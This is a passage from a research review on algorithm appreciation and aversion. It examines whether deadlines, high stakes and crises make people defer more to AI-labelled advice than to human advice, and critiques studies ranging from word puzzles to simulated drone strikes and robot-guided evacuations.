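A later experiment seems to show a much larger gap between the labels. In *Human preferences toward algorithmic advice in a word association task*, Bogert, Lauharatanahirun and Schecter (2022) gave 154 people 18 puzzles in which they had to find a word linked to several others, such as "cheese" for "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake". After giving an initial answer, participants received advice that supposedly came from an algorithm or from the consensus of other people. The algorithm group changed 31% of its answers, and the other group changed 18%.

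The algorithm group also got fewer final answers right, 66.5% against 79.7% in the group with human-labeled advice. The machine label doesn't seem to have caused this difference, because the published counts imply that the groups were already far apart before they saw any advice. About 59% of first answers were correct in the algorithm group, compared with 73% in the other group. Advice raised accuracy by about 8 percentage points in the algorithm group and 7 in the other.

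The same problem affects the figures of 31% and 18%, since people with more wrong answers have more reason to change them. The counts imply that participants in the algorithm group changed about 68% of their wrong first answers and about 6% of their correct ones, compared with about 60% and 3% in the other group. The gap between the labels is smaller than the headline figures suggest, though the study still found one after accounting for whether the first answer was right.

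It isn't clear why the algorithm group started out worse. The groups may have differed by chance, or people who expected an algorithm's help may have tried less hard. The earlier photograph experiment weakly supports the second explanation, since people receiving algorithm-labeled advice spent slightly less time on their own estimates. However, this difference did not appear on the first question, before they had seen any advice.

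Participants in the word-association study were also more confident in their final answers when the advice was labeled as an algorithm's. Bad advice with that label left them about as confident as good advice labeled as the crowd's. This fits the idea that people treat the label as a sign of quality, but the puzzles are a poor test of what happens when people can't check the advice, because a suggested answer such as "cheese" takes only a moment to check.

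### When the answer comes quickly

People also judge advice by how long the adviser took, and they judge machines and humans differently. In the sales experiment by Efendić and colleagues, participants learned whether each forecast had come quickly or after a delay, then rated its accuracy from 1 to 7.

| Adviser | Quick forecast | Slow forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 4.91 | 4.69 |
| Human colleague | 3.34 | 4.85 |

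Participants thought a slow colleague was about as accurate as a slow algorithm, but they trusted a quick colleague much less than a quick algorithm. They took slowness as a sign of effort in both the colleague and the algorithm. They valued effort from a human doing a difficult task, but it did not affect how they judged an algorithm doing an easy one.

A deadline may lead people to trust a human adviser less than a machine, because advice that arrives in time usually has to be quick. If a radiologist and an AI each have three seconds to look at an image of a wrist, the doctor they advise may suspect the radiologist of guessing but see nothing odd about the AI's speed. The doctor could then favor the AI because the advisers were rushed, even if the doctor has plenty of time to think about the advice. An experiment that shows prewritten advice under two labels would miss this effect unless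 participants also learned how long each adviser had taken.

The effect of speed on human advice is probably smaller than the table shows, because the question reminded participants how quickly the adviser had answered and asked them to judge accuracy with that in mind. In two earlier experiments without the reminder, the differences between slow and quick human advice were 0.15 and 0.25 standard deviations, compared with 0.85 here. All three experiments also used imaginary situations.

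An algorithm's speed also affected people's choices when real money was involved. Efendić and colleagues showed 200 people an algorithm's predictions for 12 English football matches. The screen listed a response time of about 1 to 3 seconds for some predictions and 11 to 13 for others. Participants chose three predictions and earned five pence for each that came true. The faster predictions made up 63.5% of their choices.

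The effect was stronger among American participants (67.6%) than among British ones (59.3%), who knew more about the league. This is consistent with people relying on superficial cues when they can't judge the advice itself. The two groups may differ in other ways, but the result is more relevant to advice people can't check than most of the evidence on labels.

Slower answers can make a machine look better. When Efendić and colleagues described a forecast as very difficult because little information was available, participants thought slower answers were more accurate. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, by Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), 240 participants used a chatbot for creative work or advice, with a delay of 2, 9 or 20 seconds before each response began. Those who waited 2 seconds rated the responses as less thoughtful and less useful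 than those who waited longer did, and participants often took the delay as a sign that the AI was deliberating.

But in *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), slower responses made virtual characters seem less competent and made people less willing to talk to them again. People's expectations of the task may explain the difference. A pause seems strange in a conversation but reasonable when someone asks a chatbot about a career decision. An instant report of a fracture from image-recognition software may therefore seem more reliable than an instant diagnosis from a chatbot that is supposed to reason through the patient's history.

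### Information or social pressure?

People follow advice partly because they think it is right, which psychologists call informational influence, and partly because they want approval or feel they ought to go along with others, which is called normative influence. If people in a hurry defer to machines because they assume machines are accurate, the influence is informational, and their deference should weaken when they learn the machine is no more accurate than a person.

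In *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams* (Zhong, McKinlay and colleagues, 2026), sixty people played an assistant physician deciding between appendicitis and another bowel disease. They saw one symptom and the diagnoses of one to three clinicians, who were either human or AI. Participants knew that the symptom and every clinician pointed to the right disease 66.7% of the time, so an ideal reasoner would have given each the same weight.

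The researchers estimated these weights from participants' confidence, using a model in which the evidence for each disease adds up:

log odds of a disease = sum of (weight × ln(accuracy / (1 − accuracy)))

Each source counts for the disease it points to and against the other. An ideal reasoner gives every source a weight of 1. Participants gave weights of 1.41 to the symptom, 1.00 to human clinicians and 0.87 to AI clinicians, a small gap in favor of the human label. If the symptom pointed to appendicitis and a single clinician disagreed, these weights imply about 57% confidence in appendicitis when the clinician was human and 59% when it was an AI, ignoring a slight general lean toward appendicitis.

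Zhong and colleagues interpret the extra weight on human advice as normative influence, because the human and AI advice had the same stated accuracy. That is possible, but participants may not have believed that the AI was as accurate as the humans. They may also have suspected that several AI clinicians were copies of one system that would make the same mistakes, even though the instructions described their information as independent. Either would be an informational reason to give the AI less weight. The researchers acknowledge that participants may have seen human advice as more valid.

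A second study with 50 people varied the accuracy of the human and AI clinicians and showed participants that accuracy in bar charts. The weights on both clinicians' advice fell to 0.30, so the preference for humans disappeared. But participants used the evidence poorly, choosing the more likely disease 68% of the time whether its probability was 56% or 99%. The label may have stopped mattering because people had trouble using any of the advice.

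Still, neither study found a preference for AI when participants knew how accurate each adviser was. This suggests that the machine's advantage in other experiments comes partly from what people assume about its accuracy. But when Vodrahalli and colleagues told participants that human and AI advisers were both 80% accurate, the label still affected how often people used the advice. People may not fully believe a stated accuracy, or may think it doesn't apply equally to every question.

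### Obeying a rule set by an AI

People could also defer to a machine because they see it as an authority. *AI versus humans as authority figures* (Suri, Gächter and Kube, 2026) tested this with a rule that gave participants no useful information. Each of 977 Americans saw 20 ten-cent coins, which disappeared one per second. They could press a button at any time and keep what was left. The rule was to wait until a minus sign changed to a plus, which happened after 12 seconds, so following it cost them at least $1.20. Nobody enforced the rule, and breaking it harmed no one.

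Participants followed the rule 64.3% of the time when they read that ChatGPT had chosen it, and 63.9% when they read that another user of the survey website had. The study was large enough that a difference of more than 6.7 percentage points is unlikely. Suri and colleagues had expected people to obey the human more. Participants did feel less close to ChatGPT than to the other user (3.9 against 5.7 on an 11-point scale), but they followed the rule about as often.

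There was no correct answer for the rule to reveal, so accuracy was irrelevant. The lack of a difference between the labels is therefore consistent with the idea that people favor machine advice because they think it is accurate, rather than because they feel obliged to obey a machine. But the rule appeared in the experimenters' instructions under both labels, so participants may have been obeying the experimenters. Compliance was also similar in earlier experiments that did not name another rule setter. A stranger on a survey website also has little authority, so the result may not apply to a junior doctor choosing between an AI and a senior colleague who could be annoyed if ignored.

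### What this explanation predicts under a deadline

For analytic tasks, such as forecasting sales or counting people in a photograph, a deadline should widen the label gap in the machine's favor, at least until people are so unsure of themselves that they would follow any adviser. The effect should be strongest when the advice is hard to check, people know little about the adviser's record, and the human alternative is not an expert. For the emergency doctor, the label "human expert" also signals quality. If the doctor thinks a radiologist is better than the AI, a deadline should widen the gap in the radiologist's favor.

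The same reasoning suggests that hurried people might turn more strongly to humans for personal or moral advice. This would fit the finding in *AI aversion or appreciation?* that people favor AI only for impersonal tasks at which it seems more capable. MIT Sloan gives the example of predicting sales. Someone deciding whether to forgive a friend may assume that another person would understand the situation better, and rely on that assumption more when there is no time to consider the advice itself. None of these experiments tested personal or moral advice under a deadline, so this prediction is the most speculative.

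An experimenter could distinguish this explanation from the threshold account by asking participants beforehand how accurate they think each adviser is. If assumed accuracy explains the effect, a deadline should push people toward whichever source they rated higher. If the deadline only removes extra caution toward AI, the gap should shrink toward zero whatever people believe. Another test would be to tell participants that both sources have the same record, provided they believed it. Both tests would need a time limit that lets people read the label but not examine the advice.

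## Experiments that vary the label and the time limit together

Van Rossum and Voorter each varied the label on the advice and the time people had to consider it, but neither found that a deadline made people prefer a machine's advice to a person's. Some other results appear to support the claim that deadlines favor machines more strongly, but most come from experiments that changed something else along with the deadline or had no human adviser for comparison.

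### Two patterns behind a positive interaction

An experiment that combines two labels with two time conditions produces four averages. The interaction is the label gap with a deadline minus the label gap without one:

interaction = (AI − human, with deadline) − (AI − human, without deadline)

A positive interaction means the deadline moved the gap in the AI's favor, but it doesn't show which source people preferred. This table uses invented weights of advice to show two very different ways a positive interaction can arise.

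| Pattern | No deadline (human, AI) | Deadline (human, AI) | Label gap | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing preference for AI | 0.30, 0.35 | 0.40, 0.52 | 0.05, then 0.12 | +0.07 |
| Vanishing aversion to AI | 0.40, 0.30 | 0.45, 0.45 | −0.10, then 0 | +0.10 |

The vanishing aversion produces the larger interaction, although people in that example never give the AI more weight than the human. If time pressure strengthens a preference for AI, the tag beside the emergency doctor's X-ray matters most when the doctor is rushed. If time pressure instead removes an aversion to AI, the tag matters only when the doctor has time.

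For yes-or-no decisions, whether there is an interaction can depend on the scale. Suppose unhurried people follow human advice 50% of the time and AI advice 60%, while hurried people follow human advice 80% of the time and AI advice 86%. The gap shrinks from 10 percentage points to 6, which is a negative interaction. But many researchers analyze such decisions with odds, the chance of following advice divided by the chance of not following it. The odds of following the AI are about 1.5 times the odds of following the human in both conditions, so there is no interaction on that scale.

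Another common mistake is to compare significance levels instead of the gaps themselves. Suppose the label gap is 0.11 with a deadline and 0.08 without one, each with a standard error of 0.05. The gaps differ by only 0.03, with a standard error of 0.07, which is no evidence that the deadline changed the gap. But because only the gap with the deadline is statistically significant, a reader might wrongly conclude that the deadline created a preference for AI.

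### Why interactions need large samples

Interactions are harder to detect than overall label gaps because they depend on a difference between two differences. Suppose each of the four groups has *n* people, and individual weights of advice have a standard deviation of *s*. The standard errors are:

overall label gap: *s* / √*n*

interaction: 2*s* / √*n*

Experimenters estimate the overall gap in deference between the labels from all participants. The interaction is the gap under time pressure minus the gap without it. Each of these gaps comes from only half the sample, and their errors combine, so the interaction's standard error is twice that of the overall gap. Halving a standard error takes four times as many people, so an experimenter needs four times the sample to detect an interaction as large as the overall gap, and 16 times the sample if the interaction is half as large.

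The experiments by Logg and colleagues imply a standard deviation of roughly 0.35 for the weight of advice. Based on that figure, the table shows how many people an experiment would need for an 80% chance of detecting each effect at the usual 5% significance level. The calculation assumes each person contributes one weight in one of the four conditions.

| Effect | Size | People needed |
|---|---|---|
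| Overall label gap | 0.15 | About 170 |
| Interaction as large as that gap | 0.15 | About 680 |
| Vanishing aversion in the example above | 0.10 | About 1,540 |
| Growing preference in the example above | 0.07 | About 3,140 |

Experiments need fewer people if each person makes many decisions, or works both with and without a deadline, because stable differences between individuals then cancel out. Small interactions are still hard to detect. Bogert and colleagues needed 1,500 people, each judging several photographs, to show that harder questions widened the label gap by about 0.04. If deadlines have a similar effect, an experiment with 70 or 80 people would usually miss it. If an experiment that small does find a significant interaction, the estimate is probably too large, because only an overestimate would have reached significance.

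### A bias against poor AI advice

In van Rossum's experiment, 74 people judged patterns that looked like QR codes, with advice from either an AI or a human. Each participant had only one kind of adviser, worked both with and without time pressure, and received advice that was right 60% of the time in some cases and 80% in others. Van Rossum fitted a diffusion model to the participants' choices and response times.

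Advice mainly changed people's starting point. They leaned further toward agreeing when the advice was more accurate and when they were under time pressure, but these effects depended on whether the advice was labeled as coming from an AI or a human. With enough time, people leaned toward disagreeing with the AI that was right 60% of the time, and time pressure reduced that lean. Time pressure did not increase reliance on the AI that was right 80% of the time. It increased agreement with human advice only when that advice was right 80% of the time.

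The deadline seems to have moved the label gap toward the AI for poor advice, as in the example of a vanishing aversion, and toward the human for good advice. If this is right, whether deadlines favor machines depends on the quality of the advice, and a hospital with a very accurate AI might see the opposite of what the claim predicts. An experimenter who averaged over good and poor advice could also find no interaction, because the two changes would partly cancel out.

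The lean against the weaker AI was also a mistake, because people who know only that advice is right 60% of the time should lean slightly toward agreeing with it. The deadline reduced the lean against the AI, so it may have improved these decisions. Van Rossum concludes that people penalized the AI more harshly than the human for its errors, which resembles the aversion Dietvorst and colleagues found after people had seen an algorithm make mistakes.

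Van Rossum draws many conclusions from only 74 people. An even split would put 37 under each label, and a comparison between groups of that size has at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about 0.65 standard deviations or more. Most of the label gaps Logg and colleagues found were smaller, between 0.33 and 0.44. Several of van Rossum's conclusions also rest on an effect being significant for one kind of advice and not for another, which is weaker evidence than a direct test of the difference. The reversal between good and poor advice is therefore an interesting possibility that needs to be tested in a larger experiment.

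### A trust game with no effects

Voorter's null result came from a game about trusting strangers. In each round, participants could keep €10 or pass it to a partner, in which case it grew to €40. The partner could then split the money equally or keep all of it. Participants saw the partner's last three moves along with a recommendation. The experimenters wrote all the recommendations but presented them as coming from either ChatGPT or another participant.

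Each of the 71 participants made 16 choices with advice and no timer, eight under each label, and then another 16 with a seven-second countdown, during which the word "HURRY" appeared. The table shows the rates at which their choices matched the advice, calculated from the thesis's counts.

| Label | No timer | Timer |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 58.8% | 59.3% |
| Another participant | 58.1% | 57.6% |
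| Label gap | 0.7 points | 1.8 points |

Another table in the thesis lists rates of about 41%, but these appear to be the shares of choices that went against the advice, since they almost exactly equal 100 minus the percentages above. The conclusion is the same either way. With both labels combined, participants' choices matched the advice in 664 of 1,136 cases without the timer and in the same number with it.

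The timer increased the label gap by about one percentage point, which could easily be chance. The published odds ratio for the interaction is 1.05, with a 95% interval from 0.75 to 1.46. When people follow advice about 58% of the time, that interval corresponds to a change in the label gap of between roughly −7 and +9 percentage points. Voorter calculated before the study that detecting an odds ratio of 1.5 would take at least 104 people. The study had 71, but each made 32 choices, so the result still counts against an interaction that large in this game. A change of a few points remains possible, and the interval may be too narrow if people differ in how they respond to each label.

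#### Whether the order matters

The timed block always came second, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the timer from the effect of practice. By then, participants had played dozens of rounds and may have settled on a quick rule, such as passing the money to any partner who had shared it at least twice. A seven-second limit would hardly restrict someone using such a rule. Participants may also have grown bored, and Voorter suggests that they may have come to care less about their decisions over time. If practice made them rely less on advice and the timer made them rely more, the two effects could have canceled out and produced the identical totals.

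The fixed order is less of a problem for the interaction. Participants met the two labels in random order within each block, so practice would distort the interaction only if it changed their response to ChatGPT and to other participants by different amounts. They never learned what their partners did, so they had little chance to discover that either adviser was better. Voorter kept the order fixed to prevent time pressure from carrying over into untimed rounds, a reasonable concern given that people in the alien puzzles of Swaroop and colleagues kept up their faster pace after the timers were removed. A comparison group that played both blocks without a timer would have avoided both the practice and carryover problems.

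The weak influence of the advice is probably a bigger limitation. Participants followed it 58% of the time, not far above the 50% expected if they had ignored it and it matched their own choices half the time. If people hardly used the advice, neither the label nor the deadline could change much. Both blocks also included rounds without advice, which Voorter removed before the analysis. Those rounds could show what people chose based on a partner's history alone, and whether the timer changed those choices.

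Small changes to the game may also have removed the effect of the label. Voorter reports that Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) used a fuller version of the game and found that people followed ChatGPT more often than human experts, even against their own judgment. ChatGPT gave reasons for its advice in that version, whereas Voorter's participants saw only a short recommendation. They may have thought of both advisers as someone or something at another computer with no special knowledge of the game.

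### Time pressure and mental load

Voorter treated the timer as a way to increase cognitive load, the amount of mental effort a task demands. Researchers more often increase cognitive load by giving people something to remember, such as a sequence of digits, while they make decisions. This leaves less attention for the decision but doesn't reduce the time available. A busy doctor may well face both problems, having ten seconds to read an X-ray while trying to remember three other patients.

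Of the crossed experiments, the one by Yang and colleagues (2025) supports the claim most. They tested time pressure and cognitive load separately. Voorter reports that time pressure increased both people's trust in algorithms and how often they took an AI's advice, while cognitive load had no effect on that trust. Voorter treats algorithm trust as the difference between how often people take advice from an AI and from a human, which is the label gap, so on that reading the results match the claim's prediction. However, Voorter summarizes the study only briefly, gives no effect sizes, and does not say whether hurried people came to prefer the AI or only lost a preference for the human.

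Researchers can't assume that time pressure and cognitive load are interchangeable. If Yang and colleagues are right, an experiment that makes people remember digits may miss an effect that a deadline would produce. Someone remembering digits can still take a few extra seconds to think about the advice, which a deadline prevents.

In *Offloading under cognitive load*, people were willing to hand over parts of an attention-demanding task to a computer partner. The study did not offer them a human partner, so it can't show whether they wanted a machine in particular or would have welcomed any help. But the paper suggests that people receiving medical advice might prefer an algorithm to a doctor if they knew the doctor was overloaded, because a machine doesn't share human limits on attention. In that case, as with a colleague's quick forecast, the adviser is the one under strain.

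Kikken (2021), in *Advice utilization under stress*, examined how stress from time pressure affects the use of algorithmic and human expert advice. Cai (2024), in *Algorithm Aversion in the Audit Setting*, asked whether time pressure reduces auditors' aversion to algorithms. The public catalog entries for these two Rotterdam School of Management theses list no results, so they don't add evidence for either side. A trial registered in August 2026, *Cognitive Load and Reliance on AI Recommendations*, can test the claim about labels only if some participants receive the same recommendations under a human's name.

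### When the crisis brings the deadline

One experiment reportedly found that people gave AI advice more weight than human advice in crises. Each of its 116 participants made decisions in crisis and non-crisis situations, with advice from an AI and from a human. Only the crisis situations had a time limit, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the limit from the effect of the crisis.

A crisis could change how people see the advisers even without a time limit. They might think that a machine won't panic as a person might, or that a crisis requires calculation more than personal understanding. They might also assume that the adviser had to answer quickly, and Efendić and colleagues found that a quick answer makes people trust a human's forecast less but not an algorithm's. But a crisis also raises the stakes, and people in the meta-analysis by Zehnle and colleagues were, if anything,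 less favorable to AI when decisions had serious consequences.

Response times in the experiment differed between crisis and non-crisis situations, but there was no sign that the time limit affected AI and human advice differently. In non-crisis situations, people made their final decision faster than their first one, by 416 milliseconds with human advice and 358 milliseconds with AI advice. In crises, the figures were 267 and 112 milliseconds. This speedup shrank more with AI advice, but the interaction was far from significant (p = 0.47). The researchers think the difference between the situations probably reflects the time limit.

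Experimenters would have to add crises without a time limit and ordinary decisions with one to separate the explanations. If people favored the AI in every crisis, with or without a time limit, that would suggest the crisis was the cause. If they favored it whenever time was short, even for ordinary decisions, that would support the claim about deadlines.

### Losing confidence in oneself

A much larger experiment suggests that a deadline can lead people to choose a machine by reducing their trust in themselves, without increasing their trust in the machine. Online, 1,840 participants did a task from Dietvorst and colleagues, using five facts about a US state to predict its rank by number of departing airline passengers. They could base their bonus on their own forecast or an algorithm's. A perfect forecast earned a dollar, and each rank of error reduced this by 15 cents.

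Some participants first made ten practice forecasts and saw after each one how far they and the algorithm had been from the true rank. Others chose without practice or feedback. Separate groups had only 12 seconds to decide. The table shows the share who chose the algorithm. The figure for people with a time limit and no feedback is an estimate from the published test statistics.

| Experience before choosing | No time limit | 12-second limit |
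|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 67% | About 70% |
| Feedback on ten forecasts | 47% | Almost 56% |

Feedback made people less willing to use the algorithm, as in the original study. Among people who had received feedback, the time limit made them more willing to use it again. Telling some participants to "do your best" for fixed pay made no significant difference, nor did letting others choose which facts the algorithm would use.

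The time limit reduced participants' reported confidence in their own forecasts but did not significantly change their confidence in the algorithm. In a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect occurs through another measured variable, lower self-confidence accounted for at least part of the increase in people choosing the algorithm. Dietvorst and colleagues, by contrast, found that feedback turned people away from the algorithm by lowering their confidence in the algorithm itself. The time limit seems to have made people's own forecasts less appealing without restoring their confidence in the algorithm.

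Choosing the algorithm was usually the better decision. People who relied on it earned an average bonus of 49 cents, compared with 27 cents for those who relied on themselves. The researchers suggest that managers could use time pressure to get forecasters to accept a better algorithm, for example by shortening deadlines or releasing data later. That seems risky, because making people less sure of themselves might also lead them to accept an algorithm that forecasts worse than they do.

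#### How strong the result is

The increase from 47% to almost 56% is less secure than it might seem from the sample of 1,840, because that total is split across eight groups and this comparison involves only 442 people. The test was also one-sided, so it counted only a change in the predicted direction. If the two groups were about equal in size, the more usual two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.06, just above the conventional threshold of 0.05.

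It is also unclear whether the time limit reduced the effect of feedback in particular. Feedback lowered the share choosing the algorithm by about 20 percentage points without the limit and about 14 with it. The 6-point difference has a standard error of roughly 6, so it could easily be chance. The time limit might make people somewhat more willing to choose an algorithm whether or not they have seen it make mistakes.

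Exclusions are another reason for caution. The researchers excluded 1,192 of the 3,032 participants (39%), including 865 who never answered the question about whose forecast to use. If the 12-second limit made careful or hesitant people more likely to miss that question, the remaining participants could differ from those in the untimed group. The exclusion rate was similar in the original study, which had no time limit, so this may not have happened, but the two groups could still have lost different kinds of people.

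The evidence about self-confidence is also partly correlational. The researchers randomly assigned the time limit, so it probably did lower confidence, but they did not randomly assign confidence. People who wanted to use the algorithm for another reason, such as to avoid thinking about the task, might also have reported less confidence in their own forecasts.

#### What it implies for human advice

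The forecasting experiment let people choose only between their own forecast and an algorithm's, so it can't show whether hurried people wanted an algorithm or would have accepted help from anyone. Someone who no longer trusts their own forecast has as much reason to hand the decision to a competent colleague as to an algorithm. In Logg and colleagues' experiment, for example, a deadline might have raised the share of people who chose a model over themselves (66%) without changing the share who chose it over another participant (88%).

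A simple model shows why lost self-confidence might increase deference without changing the label gap much. If a person's errors and an adviser's errors are independent and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the best weight to give the advice is:

weight of advice = own squared error / (own squared error + adviser's squared error)

"Squared error" here means the average of the squared distances from the true answer. Suppose a person expects a squared error of 1 from themselves, 2 from a human adviser and 1.5 from an AI. The weights are 1/3 (0.33) for the human and 1/2.5 (0.40) for the AI. If a deadline doubles the squared error the person expects from themselves, the weights rise to 0.50 and 0.57. The person relies much more on both advisers, but the label gap is still about 0.07. If the person loses even more confidence in themselves, the gap shrinks, because they give a high weight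 to any adviser.

Real people may not reason as ideally as this model assumes. They may also respond differently when they must either accept or reject advice, since a small loss of confidence can then lead them to accept one adviser's advice but not the other's. Still, the example shows that hurried people can defer to a machine much more than they otherwise would, and even believe it is better than a human adviser, while the deadline barely changes their preference between the two.

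### Which explanation fits best

The table compares these results with three explanations: a deadline removes extra caution toward AI (threshold), makes people rely on their assumptions about each source's accuracy (assumed quality), or makes them trust themselves less (lost self-confidence).

| Prediction or result | Threshold | Assumed quality | Lost self-confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted change in the label gap | An existing gap in the human's favor shrinks | Widens in favor of the source people think is better | Changes little |
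| Van Rossum: less bias against poor AI advice | Fits | Doubtful | Fits in part |
| Van Rossum: more agreement with accurate advice only from humans | Does not fit | Fits if people thought the human was better | Fits for the human only |
| Voorter: no change in deference or the gap | Fits if people felt no extra caution toward ChatGPT | Fits if people thought both sources equally good | Does not fit if the timer reduced confidence |
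| Forecasting: more people chose the algorithm over themselves | Not tested | Possible | Fits best |

None of the explanations accounts for all the results. The threshold account best fits the results for the weaker AI in van Rossum's experiment, where hurried people treated the AI and the human more alike. But van Maanen and colleagues traced the label's effect to the threshold, not to the initial lean that changed in van Rossum's experiment.

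Lower thresholds could still explain why people seemed readier to agree under time pressure, if the model measures the lean relative to the threshold. But lower thresholds should also have made the lean against the weaker AI look stronger, and it became weaker. People's attitude to the poor advice apparently changed when they had to hurry, perhaps because they had less time to recall the AI's mistakes or look for new ones.

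The assumed-quality account is harder to judge because neither thesis shows that people expected one source to be more accurate. At the end of Voorter's experiment, participants rated how useful they found the advice from ChatGPT and from other people. Comparing those ratings with each person's choices would partly test the account, although people might rate advice as useful because they had followed it. The account explains van Rossum's results on accurate advice only if participants thought the human was better. It would predict the opposite result if they thought the human was worse.

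Self-confidence explains the forecasting results well, but the trust game results are harder to explain. If the timer had made Voorter's participants less sure of their decisions, they should have followed both kinds of advice more often, and they did not. But the timer may not have made them less sure. Seven seconds may have been plenty of time to consider three earlier moves, especially after so much practice, and Voorter did not report whether people felt rushed or answered faster. The forecasters had 12 seconds for a more complicated decision, and they did report less confidence. A deadline probably has to make a task harder before it can change how people use advice.

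Yang and colleagues' results would also be hard to explain by lost self-confidence alone. Remembering a sequence while making a decision should lower people's self-confidence, as a deadline does, but only the deadline reportedly increased trust in algorithms. The memory task may have been too easy to affect self-confidence, and asking participants to rate theirs under each kind of pressure would help show whether it was.

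The most useful next experiment may be a simple extension of the forecasting study that offers another forecaster's prediction as an alternative to the participant's own. If a deadline also made people about nine percentage points more likely to choose the other forecaster, lost self-confidence would be enough to explain the original result. If the deadline raised only the algorithm's share, the explanation would have to involve something particular to machines. The experiment would need nearly 3,900 people to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a nine-point rise for the algorithm from no rise for the human, more than twice the number analyzed across all eight groups in the original study.

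## Decisions where lives are at stake

When people have time to think, they seem less willing to leave a decision to a machine if the consequences are serious. A deadline could weaken that reluctance, or strengthen it by making people turn to the human experts they already trust. No experiment has varied the stakes, the source label and the time limit separately, so it isn't clear which happens. In the largest relevant study, 9,000 adults identified military aircraft. Faster, harder rounds increased their deference to an algorithm and to a human analyst by about the same amount.

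### Serious consequences and the choice of a machine

In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023) asked 143 students in Germany to imagine running a business and to choose whether a specialized algorithm or a human expert would carry out a service for its customers. Each student read about one of six services. For all six, the algorithm had a 70% chance of success and the expert 60%. Students drew a card from a pack of ten to determine whether the service succeeded, and earned €4 if it did. The pack had seven winning cards for students who chose the algorithm and six for those who chose the expert.

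The researchers predicted that people would think harder about grave decisions and so choose the algorithm more often. Instead, about 49% of students chose the human expert for the three most serious services, compared with 29% for the other three.

| Service | Seriousness, rated 0 to 10 | Chose the human expert |
|---|---|---|
| Reading MRI scans | 9.4 | 46% |
| Driving passengers | 8.9 | 48% |
| Assessing criminal case files | 8.7 | 55% |
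| Choosing recipes | 7.9 | 39% |
| Matchmaking | 6.3 | 25% |
| Forecasting the weather | 5.5 | 24% |

The direction of the effect is fairly consistent across the services, but its size is uncertain. The observed difference was 20 points, but with 71 and 72 people in the two groups, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 36 points. The services also differ in ways other than seriousness. For example, students may have doubted that an algorithm beats a doctor at reading scans, whatever the instructions said. Filiz and colleagues cite an earlier study in which larger consequences made no difference. In the meta-analysis by Zehnle and colleagues, the estimated effect of high stakes was in the same direction as the 20-point difference but was not significant. Greater reluctance in serious cases would fit the finding that people prefer human advice mainly when they have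 to act on it.

The money at stake was the same for every service, so only the scenario changed. A hospital manager who would be held responsible for a missed tumor might look at the success rates more carefully than a student who stood to lose €4.

There was no deadline, and the effect of adding one would depend on why people are reluctant to follow machine advice. If they are being extra cautious, a deadline may cut that caution short. The label gap should then move further toward the machine in grave decisions than in trivial ones, because there is more caution to remove. If people think that humans are better at such tasks, the gap should move toward the human. Some people may simply feel that a human ought to decide, and a deadline might not change that because the feeling takes no time to apply. The crisis experiment with 116 people can't settle this, because its stakes and its time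 limit changed together.

### Random advice about missile strikes

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) put people in control of a simulated armed drone. Participants saw eight aerial photographs for 650 milliseconds each, half marked with a symbol for enemies and half with one for civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again, and decided whether to fire a missile. They did this 12 times without learning whether they were right.

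The robot told participants that it could make mistakes, but not that its opinions were random. It disagreed with them half the time. The researchers showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction after a drone strike to make them take the task seriously.

| Measure | Laboratory experiment (135 people) | Online experiment (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| First answers correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
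| Answers correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Reversed their identification after disagreement | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed their decision about firing after disagreement | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Kept their identification after agreement | 98.8% | 97.8% |

*Study* (2024), UC Merced's press release, rounds these results to two thirds of people changing their minds and accuracy falling from about 70% to about 50%. The published drops in accuracy apply only to the half of the rounds in which the robot disagreed. People almost always kept their answers when it agreed, so overall accuracy probably fell to about 63% in the laboratory and 53% online.

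The final accuracy of 41.3% is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. If people start at 65.0% accuracy and reverse 67.3% of their answers, at the same rate for right and wrong ones, they end at 44.8%. But Holbrook and colleagues found that participants were less likely to reverse correct answers than wrong ones, which should have left their accuracy above 44.8%. The real drop online may therefore have been smaller than reported, unless first answers happened to be much more accurate in the rounds where the robot disagreed.

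Participants seem to have followed the robot because they thought it was better at the task. In the online experiment, they rated its ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. In the laboratory, people who reversed their answers had been 49% confident in them, compared with 66% for those who kept them. The robot's appearance made little difference. People reversed 65% of their identifications when a plain machine disagreed by text and 68% when an animated humanoid did. A robot standing in the room was no more persuasive than one projected on a screen.

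The experiments are strong evidence of overreliance but not of a preference for machines, because no participants heard the same random opinions from a human partner. They are also weak evidence about the effect of deadlines, because participants had little time to look, as in the face-matching study, but enough time to answer.

There was also no version with trivial consequences, so it is impossible to say whether the stakes made people defer more or less. But one result suggests that the stakes mattered. Participants were less willing to reverse their answer when they had first identified the people on the ground as allies, so the robot had more trouble persuading them to strike than to hold fire.

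### Following a robot through smoke

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette et al., 2016) reports the best-known experiment on machine advice in an emergency. A robot led each participant to a meeting room in a real building, and it guided half of the 26 people in the main experiment badly. While participants were filling in a survey behind a closed door, artificial smoke filled the hallway and set off an alarm. When they came out, the robot was pointing to an unfamiliar exit at the back of the building, and all 26 followed its direction instead of leaving through the marked doorway they had come in by.

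*In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016), Georgia Tech's account of the research, reports 42 volunteers in total, including those in smaller follow-up tests. In some of these tests, an experimenter told participants beforehand that the robot had broken down. In others, the robot made obvious mistakes during the emergency itself. People questioned its directions only when it made these mistakes, and some still followed it when it pointed to a dark room blocked by furniture.

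The sample was small, but all 26 people followed the robot, which would be unlikely if more than about one person in nine would refuse to. The bigger limitation is that no one met a human guide who had got lost on the way to the meeting room, so we don't know whether people would have forgiven a person as readily.

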